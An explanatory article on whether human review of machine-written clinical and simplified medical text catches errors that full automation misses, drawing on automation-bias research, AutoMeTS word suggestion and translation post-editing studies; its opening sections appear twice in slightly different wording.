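# Human control over machine-written text in medicine and other high-stakes work: does it catch errors that full automation misses?

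## Three ways to divide the writing between a person and a machine

Human control over machine-written text means that a person accepts, changes or rejects what a computer has written before anyone acts on it. Hospitals rely on it for clinical notes, discharge summaries and replies to patients, police forces for incident reports, and lawyers for court filings. Most of these texts now come from large language models, which are programs trained on a very large body of text to continue a passage with likely words. Their output is fluent but sometimes wrong. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) calls the clinician who reads it the "final filter", and warns that people do not always review such text effectively or consistently.

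Some reasons to keep a person in the process are unrelated to accuracy. For example, someone has to answer for a medical record or a police report. But human review protects against error only if the final text has fewer errors than the machine's own text would have had.

### One sentence of a clinical note

Suppose a patient tells her doctor that she has had a dry cough for three weeks and no fever, and that she takes 5 mg of ramipril every morning for her blood pressure. Ramipril can cause a dry cough, so the drug belongs in the note. Software writes, "Dry cough for three days, no fever or chest pain," although nobody mentioned chest pain.

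Under **full automation**, that sentence goes into the record unchanged. The next doctor to open the file reads about a cough that began this week and has no hint of the drug that may be causing it.

Under **draft and review**, the doctor gets the whole note, reads the sentence and decides whether to sign. She may change "days" to "weeks", strike out the chest pain and add the ramipril. She may also sign it unchanged because it reads well. The draft is complete before she starts, with its wording and order already set, and her job is to notice what is wrong with it. Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) tried a variant with eye doctors in *Editing with AI*. The reviewer types an instruction and the model rewrites its own draft, so the machine writes the corrections too.

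With **step-by-step suggestion**, the doctor writes and the machine suggests the next words. She types "Dry cough for three", ignores the suggestion "days", and types "weeks". After "no fever" the machine suggests "or chest pain", which she can accept with one keystroke. Mentioning the ramipril is up to her, and the machine cannot leave it out of a sentence she is composing. Keeping the writer in charge of the content was the first argument for autocomplete in medicine. But she can forget the drug, and a run of plausible suggestions that ends in a full stop makes it easier to forget.

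### Errors that show in the text and errors that do not

The machine's sentence contains one error of each main kind. The missing ramipril is an **omission**. The chest pain is an **unsupported addition**, which much of the literature calls a hallucination. "Three days" is a **wrong detail**, because the machine gave the wrong duration for a real cough.

None of the three errors shows in the sentence itself, which is grammatical, plausible and about the right length. To find them, the doctor must check the recording or her own memory of the visit. A careful reader can sometimes catch other wrong details or unsupported additions from the page alone. Anyone who prescribes ramipril will question "500 mg", and a note that records no fever in its first line and a temperature of 39 °C in its fourth contradicts itself. An omission leaves no text to check, so a reader can notice it only from an empty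 heading or their own sense of what should be there.

This matters because omissions are not rare. *Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations* cites an evaluation in which clinicians checked nearly 13,000 sentences and found a hallucination rate of about 1.5% and an omission rate of about 3.5%.

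## Three ways to divide the writing between a person and a machine

Human control over machine-written text means that a person accepts, changes or rejects what a computer has written before anyone acts on it. Hospitals rely on it for clinical notes, discharge summaries and replies to patients, police forces for incident reports, and lawyers for court filings. The software that writes these texts is now usually a large language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to continue a passage with likely words. These models write fluently but sometimes make errors. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) calls the clinician who reads their output the "final filter" and warns that people do not always review such text effectively or consistently.

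Some reasons for keeping a person in the process are unrelated to accuracy. For example, someone has to answer for a medical record or a police report. But human review is justified as a protection against error only if the final text has fewer errors than the machine's text would have had without review.

### One sentence of a clinical note

Suppose a patient tells her doctor that she has had a dry cough for three weeks and no fever, and that she takes 5 mg of ramipril every morning for her blood pressure. Ramipril can cause a dry cough, so the drug belongs in the note. Software writes, "Dry cough for three days, no fever or chest pain." The note gets the duration wrong, omits the ramipril, and rules out chest pain, which nobody had mentioned.

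Under full automation, that sentence goes into the record unchanged. The next doctor reads that the cough began this week and sees nothing about the drug that may be causing it.

Under draft and review, the doctor gets the whole note, reads the sentence and decides whether to sign. She may change "days" to "weeks", delete the chest pain and add the ramipril, or she may find that the sentence reads well and sign it. The draft's wording, order and ending are already in place when she starts, and her job is to notice what is wrong. In *Editing with AI*, Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) tried a variant with eye doctors in which the reviewer types an instruction and the model rewrites its own draft, so the machine writes the corrections too.

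With step-by-step suggestion, the doctor does the writing and the machine suggests the next words. She types "Dry cough for three", ignores the suggestion "days", and types "weeks". After "no fever" the machine suggests "or chest pain", which she can accept with one keystroke. She is now responsible for including the ramipril, and the machine cannot drop it from a sentence she is writing. Keeping the writer in charge of the content was the first argument for autocomplete in medicine. But she can still forget the drug, and a run of plausible suggestions that ends in a full stop may make forgetting easier.

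### Errors that show in the text and errors that do not

The machine's sentence contains three kinds of error. The missing ramipril is an omission. The chest pain is an unsupported addition, which much of the literature calls a hallucination. "Three days" is a wrong detail because it misstates the duration of a real cough.

None of this shows in the sentence itself, which is grammatical, plausible and about the right length. To find the errors, the doctor must check the sentence against the recording or her own memory of the visit. A careful reader can sometimes catch other wrong details or unsupported additions from the page alone. Anyone who prescribes ramipril will question a dose of "500 mg", and a note that records no fever in its first line and a temperature of 39 °C in its fourth contradicts itself. An omission leaves no words to question, so a reader can notice it only from an empty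 heading or a sense of what should be there.

Omissions are common enough for this to matter. *Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations* cites research in which clinicians checked nearly 13,000 sentences and found omissions at a rate of 3.5%, against about 1.5% for hallucinations. *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Writing* argues, from a single constructed example, that better models may make fewer blatant mistakes and more subtle ones, which would further increase the share of errors that are hard to see. One example can't establish a trend, but the mechanism is plausible.

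### The arithmetic of remaining errors

A reviewer can take errors out, leave them in, or put new ones in. Three quantities therefore fix the result:

remaining errors = draft errors × (1 − catch rate) + introduced errors

The catch rate is the share of the machine's errors that the person removes. Introduced errors are those the person adds while editing, such as by mistyping a correct dose or deleting a true statement. Human control is useful only if the final text has fewer errors than the draft, so the person must catch more errors (draft errors × catch rate) than they introduce.

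The calculation below uses invented numbers for 100 notes. The same reviewer checks the output of a poor machine and then that of a very accurate one. In each case, she catches 60% of the errors and introduces ten of her own.

| Per 100 notes | Poor machine | Very accurate machine |
|---|---|---|
| Draft errors | 200 | 4 |
| Caught (60%) | 120 | 2.4 |
| Missed | 80 | 1.6 |
| Introduced | 10 | 10 |
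| Remaining errors | 90 | 11.6 |

She cuts errors by more than half when the machine is poor but nearly triples them when it is accurate, although her skill and care are the same in both cases. She breaks even when the drafts contain about 17 errors per 100 notes (10 ÷ 0.6).

A reviewer who finds little to correct may change less of the text and so introduce fewer errors. If she introduces one error instead of ten, review cuts the errors in the accurate machine's notes from 4 to 2.6, so it helps again, though only slightly. The benefit therefore depends largely on whether introduced errors fall as fast as draft errors do. They need not, since a doctor who rewrites every note in her own style goes on doing so however accurate the draft is. The catch rate may also fall. If she catches 20% of the draft's errors instead of 60% and introduces one, the notes end up with 4.2 errors, slightly more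 than if she had left them alone.

The sum also gives every error the same weight. A reviewer who removes a tenfold overdose but adds three misspellings makes the patient safer, even though the number of errors rises. Where a study grades errors by severity, it makes sense to calculate the sum separately for the serious ones.

### Why reviewers let errors through

Psychologists studied people who check machines long before machines wrote prose. During the Second World War, British radar operators, though trained and highly motivated, missed more submarines the longer they were on watch. The Royal Air Force asked Norman Mackworth to find out why. He had subjects watch a simulated display for rare signals. Their accuracy fell by about 10 percent in the first half hour and then more slowly, according to the National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*. This decline is called the vigilance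 decrement.

Working with automation can also make people less watchful. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people steer a simulated aircraft, manage its fuel and monitor an automatic system that checked for malfunctions. After about 20 minutes, people were much worse at noticing the system's failures if its reliability stayed constant than if it kept changing. They noticed failures very well when monitoring the system was their only task. A physician who signs notes between patients is more like the people who had all three tasks.

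Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, describes the classic experiment. Eighty students worked through 100 events on a flight simulator that each required a button press. Half had a computer aid that announced the events and gave instructions. They knew that the aid could fail and that their gauges never did. The aid failed to announce six events, and students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of them, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aid gave wrong instructions for six other events, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them, even though the correct reading was on the screen.

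People usually cite the experiment for those figures, but the aided students did better overall than the unaided ones, with 88.67 correct responses to 83.68. A person who always followed the aid would have got 88 events right and 12 wrong. Skitka's averages imply that the students caught 5.64 of those 12 errors, or 47%, but introduced 4.97 errors on the 88 events where the aid was right. That left 11.33 errors, only two thirds of an error fewer than the aid alone, even though the students had faultless instruments to check against. These were students under time pressure, not professionals reading text, so the numbers do not carry over to a hospital, but the benefit of human review there still depends on both the errors people catch and the errors they introduce.

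In a follow-up, Skitka gave some students a partner, ordered some to verify every instruction, and put the word "Verify" on some screens. None of these measures reduced errors. Teaching students about automation bias cut the average number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 out of six to 2.59, but they still missed the events that the aid missed.

A third difficulty is that people miss more targets when targets are rare. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 29 publications on visual search, which is what baggage screeners and radiologists do. In this literature, making targets rare can raise the share that people miss from 10% to 30 or 40%. Their ability to tell a target from a non-target hardly changes, but they become readier to answer that nothing is there. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation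 in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. Either way, the share of errors that people catch would drop as the machine improves and its errors become rarer.

How far this applies to prose is uncertain, because the experiments used letters, shapes, scans and simulated baggage. Caruso and colleagues also found that the shift was larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right, and doctors signing notes seldom get that feedback. They also saw signs that small studies with big effects were over-represented. The laboratory figures may therefore overstate the drop.

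*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviews 35 experiments on automation bias with modern systems, with 19,774 participants in total. Most of the experiments measured how often people agreed with a wrong recommendation. Professional experience protected people best, though not completely, and bias grew when an output was laborious to check. Three studies found no automation bias, and their participants tended to follow advice that matched what they already believed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the size of the effect seems to depend on the task, the interface and who is accountable.

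Romeo and Conti found in their review that people who saw the AI's suggestion before forming a judgment were more likely to go along with its mistakes. In draft and review, the machine always goes first. In step-by-step suggestion, the doctor has at least begun her sentence, although each proposed word still appears before she types her own.

Most of this evidence, including the trials in which physicians received advice with planted errors, concerns recommendations (a diagnosis, a score, a yes or no). Fluent prose might well make the bias worse because it sounds confident. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, calls this plausible but found no study that had tested it directly.

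### Which comparison answers the question

A hospital that brings in a drafting tool will usually compare its doctors' work with and without the tool. This shows whether the tool helps the doctors, but finding out whether their edits improve the tool's drafts also requires grading the unedited drafts. A complete test has three arms (machine alone, person alone, and person with machine) on the same documents, and graders who do not know which text came from which arm.

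Researchers have a strict standard for success here, complementarity. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) defines it with a loss L, which for present purposes can be the number of errors on a set of documents D:

L(person with machine, D) < min { L(person, D), L(machine, D) }

Combining a person and a machine is justified on accuracy only if together they do better than either would alone. To show that human review improves on full automation, the combination only has to do better than the machine. But if a person working alone would do better than both the machine and the combination, accuracy is no reason to use the machine.

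Few studies compare people alone, AI alone and the two together. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) gathered 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. Only 171 of the results included a measurement of AI alone, and in those the combination did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better partner alone. The tasks and outcomes varied widely, so neither average predicts what will happen with clinical notes. AI agents also did the searching and data extraction, with only small human audits. Still, the same team found the same pattern in 2024 with mostly older, non-generative systems. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that in the 2024 results, the combination gained 0.46 standard deviations over the better partner where the human was stronger, and lost 0.54 where the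 AI was stronger. This fits the arithmetic for the very accurate machine.

Sharma and colleagues had nine eye doctors answer 144 questions about cataract surgery. Each question was answered once unaided, once by editing a draft from GPT-4o (a model that OpenAI released in 2024) and once by instructing the model to revise its draft. Other doctors, who did not know which method had been used, rated the answers written with the model as more accurate, more complete and safer than the unaided ones. But when doctors could edit the drafts directly, they changed only 34 of the 144, so most of the "edited" answers were simply GPT-4o's. Nobody graded the original drafts separately, so the study cannot show whether the 34 edits improved anything.

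The comparison has to use the same documents because people choose which drafts to use. In *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025), an automated checker found 0.27 errors per draft in the 132 drafts that clinicians used and 0.69 in the 1,438 that they discarded. Comparing the used messages with the average draft would show a large improvement, much of which could come from selection even if clinicians corrected nothing. Some omissions, such as failing to tell the patient when to seek urgent care, were slightly more common in the drafts that clinicians kept. With 132 drafts, the difference amounts to only one or two messages, so it is weak evidence at most, but it is in the direction one would expect for errors that leave no trace on the page.

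### Why edits are not a count of errors caught

Software records every keystroke, so developers and hospitals can easily measure editing. The usual measure is edit distance, the number of character changes that turn the draft into the final text. It is a very poor measure of whether editing removes errors. Changing "days" to "weeks" in the cough note takes four character changes and corrects a mistake that could mislead the next doctor. Changing "no fever" to "afebrile" takes eight and corrects nothing. Changing a correct "weeks" to "days" also takes four, but introduces an error.

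The edits doctors made in Sharma and colleagues' study support this. Fewer than one in five (27) corrected something wrong or ambiguous, while 63 deleted surplus detail, 43 added missing or local information and 9 reworded the text.

Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Feedback*, studied 30,000 visits for which an ambient scribe had drafted the note, and estimated that more than 45% of the edited notes contained at least one change that nothing in the model's input supported. Such a change may come from what the doctor knows, such as a rash she saw that nobody described aloud or a call from the laboratory after the recording stopped, though most readers would call it a hallucination if a machine had made it. A grader who has only the recording will count her true addition as an introduced error and the machine's omission as correct. Studies that score notes against a transcript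 are therefore biased against the human editor.

A small edit distance is as hard to interpret as a large one, since a perfect draft and an unread draft both produce a distance of zero. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) sorted 207 clinicians by how they changed the vocabulary of their drafts. Most edited moderately, 28 changed so much that they had probably restructured the notes, and four changed almost nothing. The figures don't show whether those four had excellent drafts or did not read them.

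### Trust as people report it and trust as they show it

Researchers measure trust by asking people how reliable they think the machine is or how carefully they check it, or by observing what they do. They record whether people open the source, how long they spend, and above all how often they let a wrong statement stand. Accepting correct text doesn't show whether someone trusts the machine too much, because a careful reader would accept it too.

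The two measures can differ widely. Skitka's students guessed that the aid announced events correctly about 81% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, yet they followed most of its wrong instructions. Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) describes a simulator trial in which nearly all the pilots shut down an engine because of a false fire warning, though they wrote afterwards that such a warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. Romeo and Conti report that radiologists rated advice as poorer when it was labelled as coming from an AI, but still relied on it.

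Surveys of clinicians should therefore be read with caution. Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues (2026), in *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, surveyed staff at a Romanian hospital, 56 of whom regularly used tools such as ChatGPT for documentation. These users said they checked about 70% of the output line by line, and those who trusted the tools more said they checked less (a correlation of −0.31). Even if the first figure is accurate, about 30% of the output did not get a full check. But both figures rest on self-reports, which nobody compared with what the users did.

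One of the eye doctors in Sharma and colleagues' study advised patients to wait two weeks after surgery before washing their hair. When a machine-written draft said one week, he left the sentence in because it was "not completely wrong". The patient would have received the machine's advice, even though a survey would have recorded that the doctor disagreed with it.

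## Word-by-word suggestions for simplifying medical text

The case for autocomplete in medicine comes from work on text simplification, which means rewriting difficult text in plainer words while keeping its content. In *AutoMeTS*, Van, Kauchak and Leroy (2020) argued that software should not simplify medical text alone, because the rewrite must keep the important information. They proposed that software instead offer suggestions step by step, as some translation software does. They wrote that this gives users "full control over information preservation".

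Their only evidence against full automation was the claim that automatic systems omitted 30% of critical information when simplifying clinical texts. They attributed this figure to Shardlow, whose study does not contain it.

### Where the 30% came from

In *Neural Text Simplification of Clinical Letters with a Domain Specific Phrase Table*, Shardlow and Nawaz (2019) ran 299 hospital records through a freely available simplification program, a small neural network trained on Wikipedia. Shardlow then read 1,000 of the resulting sentences and sorted them into six classes.

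| Result | Sentences out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 659 |
| Changed, meaning kept | 58 |
| Critical information missing | 96 |
| One wrong word substituted | 116 |
| Wrong rewording | 46 |
| One word repeated several times | 25 |

Critical information was lost in 9.6% of the sentences. The 30% may have come from the last four classes, which add up to 283 sentences, or 28.3%, although most of those faults were wrong or repeated words. It may also have come from dividing the 96 omissions by the 341 sentences that the program changed, which gives 28%. Both figures count sentences rather than measure how much of the critical information in the records went missing.

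Even the count of 96 omissions is uncertain. Shardlow and Nawaz said that some might not be errors, since a patient may not need every detail. The count may also miss a few omissions, because a sentence with two faults went into the more severe class and omission ranked as the mildest fault.

The program was still unfit for unsupervised use, because about five in six of the 341 sentences it changed had a fault. Shardlow and Nawaz concluded that nobody should send such letters to patients without human intervention, and suggested a word processor that offers simplified sentences for the clinician to accept or refuse. They also asked crowd workers to rank four versions of each of 100 sentences by how easy they were to understand. The best automatic version had an average rank of 1.93 and the original 2.79, where 1 is easiest. But they had removed all the faulty sentences beforehand, so the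 ranking reflects what patients would read only if clinicians caught every error, and the study did not test whether they would.

### How AutoMeTS picks the next word

Simple English Wikipedia is an edition of the encyclopedia written in basic vocabulary. Van and colleagues started from a collection that pairs its sentences with sentences from the ordinary English edition. They kept pairs with at least four medical terms and removed non-medical pairs by hand, which left about 3,300. They used 70% for training, 15% for development and 15% for the final test.

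The running example is a pair of sentences about insulin. The difficult one explains that when glucose levels fall, the beta cells release less insulin and glycogen (stored sugar) turns back into glucose. The simple one is "This insulin tells the cells to take up glucose from the blood." In the test, the model is given "This" and has to predict "insulin", then is given "This insulin" and has to predict "tells", and so on up to the full stop, for twelve predictions in total.

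Ordinary autocomplete has only the typed words to go on. In simplification the software can also use the sentence that the writer is trying to simplify, so Van and colleagues put it in front of the typed words. If the difficult sentence consists of the words d₁ … dₘ and the writer has typed s₁ … sᵢ, the model predicts the next word from both:

d₁ d₂ … dₘ . s₁ s₂ … sᵢ → sᵢ₊₁

They tried this with four language models from 2018 and 2019: BERT, RoBERTa, XLNet and GPT-2. These models are tiny by today's standards, with roughly 110 to 125 million parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training). They trained each model first on 160,000 general sentence pairs and then on the medical ones.

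The four models often disagree, so Van and colleagues added a classifier that predicts which of them will be right on a given word. Each model's proposal then gets a score:

score = 0.5 × the model's confidence in its word + 0.5 × S

Here S is 0.25 if the classifier predicts that model will be right and 0 otherwise. AutoMeTS, the combined system, shows the writer the word with the highest score.

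| Correct next word | Typed words only | With the difficult sentence | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 56.23% | 62.40% | 6.17 |
| BERT | 50.43% | 53.28% | 2.85 |
| XLNet | 45.70% | 46.20% | 0.50 |
| GPT-2 | 23.20% | 49.00% | 25.80 |
| AutoMeTS | 57.89% | 64.52% | 6.63 |
| At least one of the four models right | 60.22% | 66.44% | 6.22 |

Including the difficult sentence as input improved every model's predictions, GPT-2's most of all. Choosing among the models added about two points to RoBERTa's score, and the last row shows that even a perfect chooser could have added only two more. A simple majority vote scored 48.25%, much worse than RoBERTa alone, because it gave the weaker models too much weight. All the models did poorly at the start of a sentence and improved as the writer typed more. When RoBERTa offered five words instead of one, the right word was among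 them 73.20% of the time.

### A test with a perfect writer

These numbers don't measure whether the simplified text keeps the original information. The test also counts a prediction as right only if it matches the word in the reference sentence, so a good synonym counts as wrong, as Van and colleagues acknowledged. The 35% of AutoMeTS's predictions that were marked wrong were therefore not all bad suggestions.

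The opposite problem is more serious. The simple insulin sentence leaves out the falling glucose, the reduced release of insulin and the glycogen, and it adds an explanation of what insulin does to cells, which is not in the difficult sentence. In a patient leaflet, these would be omissions and an unsupported addition, yet a model that predicted all twelve words would get full marks. Models trained on such pairs may also learn to steer writers away from the source. The paper does not report how many of the 3,300 pairs have this problem.

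The test also had no users. After each prediction, right or wrong, the software continued from the correct word, as if a writer had typed it. This simulated a writer who rejects every wrong suggestion and never forgets a fact, so the design of the test guaranteed a catch rate of 100% and no introduced errors. A chapter on the system in Van's dissertation, *Mitigating Data Scarcity for Neural Language Models* (2022), also reports prediction accuracy.

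### Simplification tools that people have used

Van and colleagues cited earlier work by Kloehn and colleagues (2018) to support the claim that interactive tools produce better simplifications. That work evaluated SubSimplify, an algorithm that generates explanations of medical terms. Two experts per language rated the explanations from 1 to 4. The English ones averaged 1.64, against 2.81 for an existing vocabulary of lay medical terms, although SubSimplify could explain far more terms (80.5%, up from 53.0%). These ratings show why a writer would need to reject many of the raw suggestions, but they don't measure how well writers do so.

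Leroy and Kauchak have also built an editor that marks difficult words in an existing text and offers simpler ones. In principle, it protects against omissions better than autocomplete does, because the original text is already on the page and a fact disappears only if somebody deletes or replaces it. With autocomplete, the writer starts with an empty line, so any fact she doesn't type is lost.

The people who tried such tools were also told to preserve the content. In *User Evaluation of the Effects of a Text Simplification Algorithm* (2013), a medical librarian chose among an algorithm's suggestions. If the simpler phrase was not a true synonym, she had to add it beside the original term instead of replacing the term. For *Evaluation of an online text simplification editor using manual and automated metrics* (2022), Leroy, Kauchak and colleagues had a health educator simplify four Wikipedia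 texts, on asthma, liver cirrhosis and two rarer diseases, and told her not to delete information. They wrote that the person's role was to prevent errors and omissions, but they counted neither. The text on pemphigus, a skin disease, shrank from 198 words to 177, and the study does not establish whether any facts were lost.

They tested comprehension with 45 readers, who found the simplified texts somewhat easier (2.55 against 2.28 on a four-point scale) and did significantly better on two of the four multiple-choice questions they answered afterwards. Correct answers rose from 37% to 57% on one question and from 33% to 59% on the other. The paper gives the same 33% and 59%, with the same test statistic, for a true-or-false question that people answered before reading, so one of the two results may be a copying error. When readers wrote down what they remembered, the educator found no significant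 difference in the number of correct facts.

Barai, Leroy and Ahmed (2025), in *Comparative Evaluation of Text and Audio Simplification*, repeated the study with recordings of the same texts and 44 listeners. The simplified versions again seemed easier, but answers to those two questions did not improve significantly, while answers to a different one did. Leroy and colleagues also mention another group's project in which expert rewriting by hand improved readers' answers and semi-automated simplification did not. The benefit to readers is therefore plausible but uncertain. A handful of questions is also a poor way to detect omissions, since a missing fact affects the score only if one of the questions covers it.

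*Text and Audio Simplification* (Leroy, Kauchak and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to a comparison with full automation. The researchers had ChatGPT, running GPT-3.5, simplify the same four original texts as the educator, using five different prompts. A medical expert who did not know which version was which preferred ChatGPT's style but rated its versions lower for content retention. We would expect this result if human control catches errors that full automation misses. But the comparison involved only one expert, one educator and four texts. The educator was also told not to delete anything, while ChatGPT received prompts such as "Simplify the following text", and those instructions might explain the whole difference in content retention.

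Research has since moved towards having the model write the whole text. *Automated Approaches of Text Simplification of Patient Education Materials* (2026), a scoping review, found 31 studies that used large language models to simplify these materials, but none that examined an AI-supported writing assistant.

### How much models now lose when they work alone

Large language models make far fewer errors than the program Shardlow and Nawaz examined. *Large language models for simplifying radiology reports* (Alabed, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) pooled 38 studies with 12,922 simplified reports. Thirty-five of the studies tested OpenAI's GPT models, and GPT-4 was tested most often. Across 13 of the studies, a pooled 7.2% of reports contained something inaccurate, missing or made up. Two studies counted clinically significant errors and found them in 0.9% of reports. Clinicians rated the reports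 4.45 out of 5 for accuracy and 4.53 for completeness. Accuracy ratings were higher for GPT-4 (4.77) than for GPT-3.5 (4.09), so the pooled figures probably understate what newer models can do.

If reports contain 0.9 serious errors per 100 and a reviewer catches 60% of them, review makes the reports safer only if the reviewer introduces fewer than about 0.54 serious errors per 100, or one in 185 reports. A radiologist who only checks a short text may well achieve this. But Alabed and colleagues found no study of real-world use, and warn that most radiology departments may not have time for the checking.

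Clinicians were more hesitant about releasing the reports to patients, with an average rating of 3.93. In the one study that asked about trust, 32 patients trusted the machine-simplified reports a great deal, though slightly less than the radiologists' own reports (4.09 versus 4.48).

Omissions appear to be a much bigger problem in Chen and Wang (2026), *Prevalent knowledge omissions*. They had six models, including GPT-4, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.3, rewrite 100 medical abstracts between March and May 2025. GPT-4 then extracted the links between diseases and related factors, such as causes, symptoms or drugs, from the original and rewritten texts and compared them. About half of the original links were missing from the rewritten texts, and about 10% of the links were new. For example, one model added a link between heart attacks and a particular mutation in the prothrombin gene.

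Omissions were more common in versions for middle-school readers than in those for postgraduates, and they remained common even when the models had to make the text longer. Chen and Wang then added instructions aimed at the most common kinds of distortion, but these made little difference except with the smallest Llama model.

This "half" is not comparable with the 7.2%, so it does not show that most errors went undetected in the radiology studies. Alabed and colleagues counted faulty reports, while Chen and Wang counted lost links. A clinician grading a report for completeness can ignore details that do not matter to the patient, but Chen and Wang counted every link equally, and many links in a research abstract are of no use to a twelve-year-old reader. Their method also depends on GPT-4 recognising the same fact in simpler words. Between 65% and 86% of the links that first looked like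 additions turned out to be paraphrases of the original, and any link that GPT-4 overlooks in the rewritten text counts as an omission. Two researchers checked 30% of the output at each stage and found error rates below 10%, so the loss is probably real. How much of it was critical is unknown, as it was with Shardlow's 96 sentences.

Another comparison suggests that omissions are the main weakness. *Patient-Friendly Simplifications of Outpatient Reports Using Large Language Models via Few-Shot Prompting* (2026) compared simplifications by Google's Gemma 3 27B with professional human ones, using reports on elderly patients. Patient representatives preferred the model's versions on every measure. One of the two experts also preferred them, but both experts rated the human versions as more complete. Patients' approval is weak evidence that a simplified text keeps the necessary information, because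 qualities they like, such as brevity, can come from leaving things out.

Fluent text can also make errors harder for reviewers to notice. *Lessons from the TREC Plain Language Adaptation of Biomedical Abstracts (PLABA) track* (2025) describes a shared task in which research teams submitted systems for rewriting abstracts. Older, rule-based programs mostly made grammatical errors, which a reader can see, while neural models write well but get facts wrong. The most fluent systems were generally also very accurate, but large, convincing fabrications still occurred, even when a system had only one source line to rewrite.

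All of this assumes that someone is available to review the text. In *Who Reviews the Rewrite?*, Dave (2026) points out that a hospital can have an expert check a leaflet before publishing it, but that patients who ask a chatbot to explain something can't count on such a check. Patients who do this at home are therefore relying on full automation.

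## Translators who take suggestions or correct a finished draft

AutoMeTS suggests words to a writer, as some translation software does. Translation is also the field where researchers have directly compared step-by-step suggestion (which translators call interactive machine translation) with draft and review (which they call post-editing). Translators have one advantage over a doctor checking a consultation note, because their source is a written sentence, usually on the same screen, and they can find an omission by comparing the two texts.

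Green, Heer and Manning (2015), in *Natural Language Translation at the Intersection of AI and HCI*, trace both methods to the 1950s. The philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who surveyed the field in 1951, introduced the term "post-editor". He thought people should work before or after the machine, "preferably not somewhere in the midst of it". In 1962 a Georgetown University project resorted to post-editing, which took slightly longer and cost more than ordinary translation. In 1993 Church and Hovy called post-editing an "extremely boring, tedious and unrewarding chore" and proposed a typewriter that would complete the translator's words and phrases.

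That idea led to TransType, an early interactive system. Simulations suggested that it could save up to 66% of keystrokes, according to Briva-Iglesias's history of the field in *Human-centered, augmented machine translation* (2025). But real translators were up to 35% less productive with it than when typing unaided, although they believed they were working faster. AutoMeTS has been tested only in simulations.

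### How the software completes a sentence

One translation system proposed "previous chemotherapy line" for *une ligne de chimiothérapie antérieure* (word for word, "one line of chemotherapy previous"), a French phrase from a drug review. A translator correcting that draft would have to rearrange the words herself. In an interactive system, she types "one", and the software looks for the best translation that begins with that word, perhaps "one previous chemotherapy line". She accepts "previous" and types "line". The software now has to continue from "one previous line", so it offers "of chemotherapy", which she accepts. She has typed two of the five words in the final translation.

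If f is the source sentence and h is what the translator has entered so far, each new proposal is

ê = the translation e with the highest score(e, f), among those that begin with h

and the software repeats this search whenever h changes. *Interactive(-predictive) Machine Translation* (2014), a set of lecture slides, gives an example in which a translator finishes a twelve-word Spanish sentence with two "word-strokes".

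The phrase about chemotherapy comes from an experiment by Green, Wang and colleagues (2014), in *Human Effort and Machine Learnability in Computer Aided Translation*. Their program showed its best complete translation in grey under each source sentence, and a menu of up to four continuations where the translator was typing. It also shaded the source words she had already covered, which made omissions easier to spot. One key inserted the rest of the proposed translation. If she pressed it before typing anything, she was correcting a finished draft, so her control depended partly on how she used the program.

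### Correcting drafts compared with translating unaided

Before they built that program, Green, Heer and Manning tested whether machine drafts help translators, in *The Efficacy of Human Post-Editing for Language Translation* (2013). They hired 48 professional translators, 16 each for Arabic, French and German, and gave them 27 English sentences from Wikipedia articles on subjects such as schizophrenia and the 1896 Olympics. Each translator translated some sentences from scratch and corrected Google Translate's March 2012 output for the others. Raters recruited online then compared the translations in pairs, using the source text and a reference translation.

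In all three languages, correcting drafts was significantly faster and the raters preferred the results, though the evidence was weaker for German. The paper describes a strong preference for post-editing in a heading, but the figures it reports there are about speed and usefulness: 69% of translators thought post-editing was the faster method, and 56% found the machine translations useful, while 15% did not. A translator could give both favorable answers and still dislike the work. One participant, who did not know that the suggestions came from Google, wrote that they were "far better than the ones of Google".

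In every language, the corrected translations were also closer to Google's wording than unaided translations of the same sentences. Green and colleagues took this as evidence that a draft primes the person who corrects it. Translators with a draft typed less and spent more of their time pausing. Some of the wording they kept must have been good, since the raters liked the results. But a translator who starts from a draft may also keep a wrong word she would never have chosen herself, and the researchers did not count such cases. The raters also did not rank Google's unedited output, so the study did not measure how much the corrections improved the drafts.

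### Suggestions compared with drafts

In their 2014 experiment, Green and colleagues compared taking suggestions with correcting a finished draft. They hired 32 professional translators, half to work from French into English and half from English into German, and analysed the work of 29. A third of the text was medical, and the rest came from software and news. Every translator used both methods, under time pressure. Professional raters then ranked the translations.

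| | French to English | English to German |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds per sentence, correcting a draft | 46.0 | 51.8 |
| Seconds per sentence, interactive | 54.6 | 63.3 |
| Extra time with interactive | 18.7% | 22.1% |
| Comparisons won by interactive, without ties | 51.2% | 49.1% |
| Quality when the translator changed more of the machine's version | Lower | Higher |

On a discharge sheet of twenty sentences, the extra time would come to three or four minutes. The gain in quality was small. After adjustment for differences between translators and sentences, the interactive versions were significantly better in French to English and no better in English to German. The paper's abstract suggests a gain in quality for both pairs, but its results support one only for French to English.

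All the translators knew post-editing, but none had used the interactive program before. Many said afterwards that with practice they could have been as fast with it as with post-editing, so learning a new tool probably caused some of the delay.

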